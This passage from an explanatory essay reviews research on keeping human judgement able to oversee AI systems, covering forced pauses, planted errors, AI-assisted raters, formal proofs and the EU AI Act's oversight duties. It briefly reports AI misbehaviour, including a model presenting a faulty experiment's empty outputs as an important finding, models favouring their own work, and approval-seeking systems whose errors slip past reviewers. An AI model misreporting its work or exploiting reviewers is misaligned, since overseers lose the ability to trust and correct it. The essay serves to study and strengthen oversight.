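Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get their strongest result by combining correction with restraint. At each stage the robot may change only the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least. It would first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, then trade well-being for engagement. The researchers prove that this method always approaches the best attainable state, though such a robot is hard to build.

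### Checking without being able to do the work

One objection is that people can safely lose the skill of doing a job if they can still check the result. A homeowner who cannot lay roof tiles can still tell that the roof leaks. The theorem partly supports this objection, since the person in it judges results and knows nothing about methods. But the homeowner finds the leak only when it rains, and a surveyor who knows how to lay tiles might have seen the fault before then.

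Experiments on people who use AI advice suggest that the two skills often go together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69 per cent of the time. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone, the AI again scored 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer scored 90 per cent.

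The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy alone can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know better when to overrule the AI. This is a hypothesis, and another possible explanation is that bird pictures give people better clues about when the AI is wrong. If the hypothesis is right, people who lose their skill at a task will also become worse at supervising an AI that does it.

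The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work, and the results show both kinds of checking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and building data tools. Each model got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch then graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

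*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. To see the mistake, a reader has to know that so many empty answers probably mean a faulty set-up, which people tend to learn by running experiments. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart, a fault that even someone who had never designed a chart could have objected to.

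### A tie that hid a large difference

Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch's staff graded the models' work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard for an employee. An organisation with similar work that chose between them by the index alone would have treated them as interchangeable.

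The October results differed in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks. The index is a useful summary of general ability, but both rounds suggest that it only loosely indicates which model will do a particular organisation's work better.

A score of 65 per cent also means only that a model's output met 65 per cent of the grading criteria, some of which are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. Someone who saw only the percentage might conclude that AI could take over two thirds of the job.

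Tests like this cover few tasks, so luck may account for part of the 17 points. Epoch also applied its own standard, and another organisation might have preferred the other model. The graders were judging possible replacements for themselves, which could have made them strict. However, the group dropped one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Epoch thus used the same standard to find the models' failures and to identify work it could safely delegate, which it could not have done if it had simply distrusted all AI.

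### Depending on experts nobody can check alone

People already rely on doctors, engineers and accountants whose work they cannot judge. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often more rational to trust an expert than to think a question through for oneself. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given figure. If physicists can reasonably trust one another in this way, perhaps everyone else can reasonably trust a good AI system.

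Trust in experts is reasonable partly because other people can check them. A patient can't assess a diagnosis, but another doctor can. Examiners have tested both doctors, and a third doctor may later testify in court about a mistake. These checks all depend on people who have the relevant skill and no reason to protect the first doctor. If every doctor consulted the same AI system, or had never learned to diagnose without one, a second opinion would mostly repeat the first.

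Experts also tend to care about things they are not rewarded for. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a poor incentive, but usually still cares whether the patient needs the operation. A system that maximises a score gives no weight to whatever the score omits. This contrast is less sharp for modern chatbots than for a route planner, because chatbots have learned a great deal about human concerns from text. It is uncertain how far they act on that knowledge when it conflicts with their training rewards.

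Dependence on human experts can also go badly wrong. Christiano imagines investors who want to do good with their money and end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have done so. This can happen without AI if clients cannot check results and advisers gain from pleasing them.

Hardwig's argument defeats the strong version of the case for keeping judgement, that every user should be able to assess every output, because nobody could do that. It does not defeat the weaker claim that someone independent should be able to assess the outputs that other people take on trust.

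### Human reviewers who make results worse

A more practical objection is that human judgement often makes a good system worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

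The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. AI has improved enormously since mid-2023, so it must now outperform people at many more tasks. For those tasks, the evidence counts against routinely giving a person the final decision.

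This evidence counts less against keeping the capacity to judge, because all the experiments had an agreed measure of success, so nobody had to find out whether the AI was working towards the right goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that help for human decision-makers can matter where full automation would be unsafe or where AI does not align with human values. Somebody also has to establish that the AI performs better than the human, using a standard independent of the AI.

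The way people and AI worked together may also explain some of the loss. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the AI gave its advice and a person then made the final decision. Combining separate judgements can work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. That advantage depends on doctors being able to reach a diagnosis on their own. If they come to think as the AI does, they will share its mistakes, and including their opinions will do little to improve accuracy.

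People may also have done badly because the experiments gave them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical study lasted one session, with 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on whether participants had been right.

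When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. When people received explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. The uncertainty range for the estimate with feedback includes zero, and no study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the results. Still, the pattern is consistent with the experiments of Jones and colleagues, in which students learned how far to trust a model only when they saw the correct answers.

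Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes a stronger objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people generally can't provide the required oversight. Requiring it may do harm by reassuring the public and making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results. In comments quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he added that overseers often must review many cases on a tight schedule.

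Human review can do harm if it reassures an agency into using an algorithm more widely. Suppose that 5 per cent of an algorithm's decisions about benefits are wrong and that hurried reviewers catch a tenth of these errors. Without reviewers, a cautious agency might let the algorithm make 1,000 decisions a year, with 50 errors. If having reviewers persuades it to allow 10,000, then 450 errors will get through. Officials would also have made mistakes in the other 9,000 cases, perhaps more than the algorithm does. But an agency that believes its reviewers catch most errors will underestimate how many get through when it compares the algorithm with its officials.

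Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that current rules for AI set out what overseers should do but include much less about whether a person can realistically do it all at every decision. The European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for overseers to watch for anomalies, resist automation bias, interpret a system's outputs and override them when necessary.

Green's objection is serious for anyone who thinks a human signature makes a decision safe. A signature shows only that somebody was present, while the argument for keeping judgement requires somebody who can tell when the system is wrong. Green would have agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then submit that case to public review. An institution would then do the judging instead of a hurried official, and it would need members or advisers who can tell good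 evidence from bad.

### If alignment gets better

AI systems may eventually follow what people want so closely that nobody needs to check them. The case for human judgement would then be much weaker, because people also make mistakes, and someone with the power to intervene can spoil a system that was working well.

A rough calculation for the feed example assumes that full optimisation ends at a utility of 20 if the objective is complete, and at 14.14 if it omits diversity and well-being. The judge who overestimates both by 3 ends at 19.08 in either case, by stopping a faulty system too late or pushing a good one too far. This judge improves the average result only if the chance that the objective is incomplete exceeds about 16 per cent, whereas an accurate judge never makes the result worse.

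In the variant with a floor of −100, the same judge lowers utility by about 3.4 units if the objective is complete and raises it by about 195 if it is not. Intervention is then worthwhile if the chance of an incomplete objective is above 1.7 per cent. As systems improve, it would therefore make sense for people to stop overruling them in everyday matters, where mistakes do little harm, before they stop in matters where a failure could be disastrous.

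To use such a threshold, people must estimate how likely the objective is to be wrong, which requires the capacity to judge. A long record of satisfied users is weak evidence that the objective is right, since users also gave high ratings to flattery and to conversations that left them with false beliefs. Developers cannot rely on another AI system for the estimate unless they have grounds for trusting that system. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

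Christiano raises the same difficulty about systems that seek influence. Anything people use to detect such systems must be able to outthink them in some respect, and if people automate the detection, the detector may come to seek influence too. Automated checking can still be useful when the task is narrow. A program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the last can be simple enough for people to trust completely, but there is no comparable test for general advice about what to do.

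Better alignment also does not determine whose wishes a system follows. If a feed perfectly carried out its company's intentions, its users would still need their own view of what is good for them.

### Who has to keep it

At present, most of the burden of judging outputs falls on users. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies tell people to check outputs and claims but give them almost no help in doing so. Users have one advantage over everyone else, which is that they know what they wanted. A driver knows that avoiding the school would have been worth an extra minute. But a single user sees only a few outputs and often lacks the knowledge to judge them.

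A profession can keep knowledge that its clients lack. It also trains its successors, so it can require some of them to learn to work unaided. But its members tend to adopt the same tools and habits at the same time. Competition makes this worse, since a radiologist who reads every scan alone before consulting an AI system will probably get through fewer of them. To keep the skill of working unaided, a profession would have to pay for the lost time or require all its members to give up the same amount of time.

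Independent auditors can compare thousands of cases and don't need to work at the system's speed. They found the bias in the American health-care tool, which doctors reviewing one patient at a time had left largely in place. Audits can also be small compared with the systems they examine. The study of Twitter's feed needed only 806 users. But auditors need access, which companies rarely grant, and standards that are independent of the system. The health-care audit relied on doctors' records of illness, and the Twitter audit relied on users' opinions of what they had read. If doctors recorded only what an AI system suggested, or users judged posts by tastes they had acquired from the feed, the auditors would be judging the system by standards it had shaped.

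Society can therefore manage with less judgement, but it must keep some in each of these places. A few well-equipped auditors can protect millions of people from a fault that shows up in statistics, but they can do little for someone deciding whether to end a friendship or leave a job. The right answer there depends on what that person values, and no profession maintains that standard for them. The Claude users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted had to recognise for themselves that the messages didn't fit what they valued, and they did so only after sending them.

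## Methods for keeping human judgement effective

Some methods are meant to make people judge an output before they act on it. Others preserve people's skill at judging outputs, or measure whether they still have it. Most of these methods take extra time or make the system less convenient to use, and researchers have tested only some of them.

### Forced pauses

A forced pause makes people think before they can accept an AI system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several kinds of pause on 199 American crowd workers. From pictures of meals, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but on a quarter of the questions it named the wrong ingredient as the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had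 to record their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its explanation picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. The figure was 27 per cent for those with a forced pause and 49 per cent for those with no AI, so the pauses recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The effects of the different kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the study is not evidence that recording an answer works better than simply waiting.

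Overall, people were right 57 per cent of the time with pauses and 56 per cent without them. If pauses helped people when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, people must have made less use of the AI's advice when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy in those cases was roughly 67 per cent with pauses and 72 per cent without. Pauses are therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

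Participants found the system more complex with pauses. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. A company that keeps whichever design its users prefer may well remove the pauses. Yet across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Asking people a question can also make them pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks for which an AI system had produced a plan and a matching draft. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

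People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question as more helpful. The two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that either question is better than none. The experiment may understate the questions' benefit, because the control group also had to pause briefly to rate the draft twice.

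Pauses would annoy people less if they came only where people needed them. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes giving a chatbot a profile of the user's expertise, so that it adds warnings mainly outside that expertise. With a language-technology specialist's profile, the chatbot intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 about medicine and law. With a literature specialist's profile, it intervened on all 30 computing questions and on none of the 30 in the humanities. No users took part, so the test shows only that a model can follow such a profile. But the idea addresses a weakness of voluntary checking, since people often don't know where their competence ends.

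### Evidence in place of a verdict

An AI system can also show people the material behind its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims each. Participants saw an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two source documents that they could open in the same window. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Across all groups, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to sources, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on them, so convenience seems to matter a lot. Explanations partly replaced reading. In the group without them, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the groups with them.

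Participants still accepted the AI's verdict 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73 per cent when it was right. Every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents helped. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A system that learns from approval could exploit that habit by quoting more numbers.

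In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of evidence on human judgement. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes what it finds, reasons about it and gives a verdict. Separate groups of about 70 people then judged sentences from chatbot answers. One group saw none of the fact-checker's output, and each of the others saw a different part of it.

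The researchers looked most closely at 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Where its verdict was right, search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent. Where it was wrong, people were right 64 per cent of the time with this evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 per cent where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered accuracy where it was wrong.

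In a later round with the same pool of raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate on the hard sentences. By then, the raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75 to 83 per cent over the whole set of sentences, most likely because of practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

### Practice without the system

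Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying task without it. This most directly addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators who only watch, but the paper reports no trial of it. Doing some unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors continued to do many colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer growths, although lost skill may not be the reason.

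The more useful the AI system, the more working time staff add by practising without it. Suppose that a firm's staff do every tenth case unaided. This adds 10 per cent to their total working time if AI halves the time a case takes, and 90 per cent if AI makes the work ten times as fast. A firm under competitive pressure will therefore find practice hardest to justify when its staff would otherwise get almost none.

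People can practise more safely on old cases with known outcomes, because no customer or patient depends on the result. They can also check their answers at once. Developers can build practice into a tool, as with the guided tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial, which largely avoided the harm that the unrestricted chatbot did to learning. To practise judging work as well as doing it, people also need finished work that contains mistakes.

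### Planted errors

An organisation can insert known errors into a system's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI agents, and giving reviewers who miss too many errors a break, a different task or retraining.

Planted errors help to show whether a fall in recorded errors comes from a better system or a worse reviewer. An estimate of the true error rate is:

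true error rate = recorded error rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose the recorded rate falls from 1 to 0.4 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the reviewer used to catch half the planted errors. If the reviewer still catches half, the estimated true rate has fallen from 2 to 0.8 per cent. If they now catch only a fifth, the estimate is still 2 per cent.

Estimating how often a reviewer catches errors requires a fair number of planted ones. A reviewer who catches half on average could catch from 6 to 14 out of 20. The estimate is also reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, whereas a system that has learned to win approval makes mistakes that reviewers tend not to recognise. The estimate is therefore likely to overstate how well reviewers catch the faults that matter most.

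Someone must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, open to misuse and subject to Goodhart's law. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors may learn to recognise which errors are planted.

### Measures for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues list pauses, practice and planted errors among other measures. They compiled the list from earlier research and added two proposals of their own, but did not test any of the measures. In the table, "no trial reported" means that neither their paper nor any other study described here gives results on how the measure affects overseers' judgement.

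| Kind | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record one's own view first, or choose whether and when to see the AI's | Trial with meal choices: partial protection |
| Friction | Answer questions about the reasoning behind an approval | Trial with writing plans: no clear gain over no question |
| Friction | Verify explicitly before a consequential step | No trial reported |
| Decision design | Limit what an agent may do without approval, review related actions together, automate routine checks, improve the interface | No trial reported |
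| Monitoring | Track how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent | No trial reported |
| Monitoring | Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | Never tested (new proposal) |
| Monitoring | Track whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | Never tested (new proposal) |
| Monitoring | Plant errors | In use at airports; no trial with AI agents reported |
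| Monitoring | Re-examine past decisions and compare agents' summaries with their logs | No trial reported |
| Monitoring | Have another AI system watch for signs of poor oversight | No trial reported |
| Training | Practise unaided, learn to read outputs critically, learn to notice one's own fatigue | No trial reported |
| Workload | Take breaks, rotate tasks, share long shifts | Earlier studies of attention and monitoring; no trial with AI agents reported |
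| Role design | Choose overseers with the right expertise and no stake in approval, and drop output targets | No trial reported |

Mitchell and colleagues argue for combining several of these measures. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on how alert the overseer is. A tired person may answer a reflective question as carelessly as they approve a plan, but a compulsory break still happens. Employers also have limited time for these measures, and without trials they have little basis for choosing among them.

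### Help for people who rate outputs

People who rate outputs for training face the same difficulties as users, and the next model learns their mistakes. Their task is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

An AI model can help raters by listing possible faults in an output, leaving them to decide which are real. This can save a lot of effort, because it is much easier to confirm that a program crashes on an empty list than to discover it. In a 2024 study summarised by Jain and colleagues, one such model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Models that report more real faults also tend to report more false ones, which take up raters' time. In Jain and colleagues' own experiment,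 a one-round debate between two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed raters.

Another approach divides the cases between people and AI. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed with it. They kept the AI's verdict where confidence was above 62 per cent and gave the remaining 280 sentences to people.

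| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people for the unsure cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence for the unsure cases | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences their majority judgement was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Giving people these sentences therefore improved accuracy, and they had to judge only about 15 per cent of the total. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

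With this method, nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. The published percentages imply that about 167 errors remained in the best version, about 125 of them in sentences that no person saw. Systematic faults are especially likely to be in those unseen sentences, because a model that has learned a mistake thoroughly will give the same wrong answer on nearly every run.

A larger study a year later did not reproduce the gain. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including lies told by models and unsafe plans by agents. The majority view of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The people and the model often erred on different items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78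 per cent. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

The models' confidence was too poor a guide to whether their answers were right. Anthropic's Sonnet model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 73 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 68 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Dividing cases works when a system's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether it is right, which seems to have been true of the fact-checker and much less so of the models judging deception.

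### An assistant with the same fault

An AI assistant, like a second human reviewer, adds little if it misses the same errors as the rater. It does harm if its approval leads the rater to drop correct objections.

An AI assistant that helps human raters check a model may share that model's faults. If both were trained on the same text, they may have learned the same outdated medical guideline, and if both were trained on similar ratings, they may both favour confident answers with many citations. The rater then sees the two systems agree and takes this as confirmation that the answer is correct.

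Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence of this risk. They tested two kinds of help from a model. The first offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and the second split the question into parts and filled in those the model was confident about. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, the accuracy of a majority of raters fell from 37 to 21 per cent with the first kind of help and from 36 to 22 per cent with the second. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because it rose by 7 and 11.5 points on questions that the model got right. People also recognised only 81 and 85 per cent of unsafe plans with the two kinds of help, compared with 90 per cent without help.

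The researchers did not design these comparisons to establish cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. But one result suggests that the help itself misled people. In some cases, the model ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one. Raters who chose from the list in these cases picked the right answer only 11 per cent of the time in one dataset and 16 per cent in another, which is worse than choosing at random from three answers. They could not see which answer the model ranked first, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer, or the reason given for it, must have seemed more convincing.

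Using a model from another company is only a partial remedy. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Judging by the fact-checking experiments, showing evidence without a verdict should reduce the risk, although an assistant can still pass on a fault through what it quotes. Developers can also have people rate a sample of outputs without help. If assisted raters find fewer faults than unassisted raters in the same outputs, the assistant is probably causing them to miss some.

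### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics and some programming, people can verify a result without trusting its author or an assistant. They write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The core of the checker is small, and it accepts a step only if fixed rules derive it from axioms or earlier steps, so a persuasive tone has no effect. If the proof passes, the conclusion is equally secure whether the author was a careful mathematician or an AI system that learned to please its grader. People need to trust only the checker and the axioms, which are the same for thousands of proofs and which anyone can inspect.

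A proof can also cover every case, which tests cannot. Nobody could prove that the program with five stored answers sorts every list. However, the checker confirms only that the program satisfies the formal statement, and people must still decide whether that statement is the one they wanted. Suppose the statement requires the output to be in ascending order, with repeats allowed. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. If the statement also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can satisfy it by returning a row of zeros. To describe sorting, the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

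Definitions can also mislead less obviously. Lean's main mathematical library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero, so that every division has a value. A theorem about fractions may therefore include cases that its reader assumed it excluded. People can catch such surprises by testing whether an absurd example, such as the program that returns an empty list, satisfies the statement. Two people can also formalise the same requirement separately and ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent, which exposes any mistake that only one of them made.

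With a formal proof, people need to read only the statement and its definitions, not follow a long argument. For a sorting program, these take a few lines, but in advanced mathematics, understanding the definitions may require an expert. Most of what people ask of AI systems has no formal statement. A program could prove that a narrow street past a school is the fastest route, but the driver would still have to decide whether saving a minute is worth driving past the school.

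### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

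- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

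These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight areas of use that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The duties remain the same. The European Parliament's official timeline, *AI Act* (2025), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

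Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these protections. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the fact-checker could be misleading, but the raters still relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could train its staff about automation bias, install a stop button and still employ overseers who miss most mistakes, which would give the public the false assurance that Green objects to. Regulators could ask companies to report how many planted errors their overseers catch, although this would test only the kinds of error that someone had anticipated.
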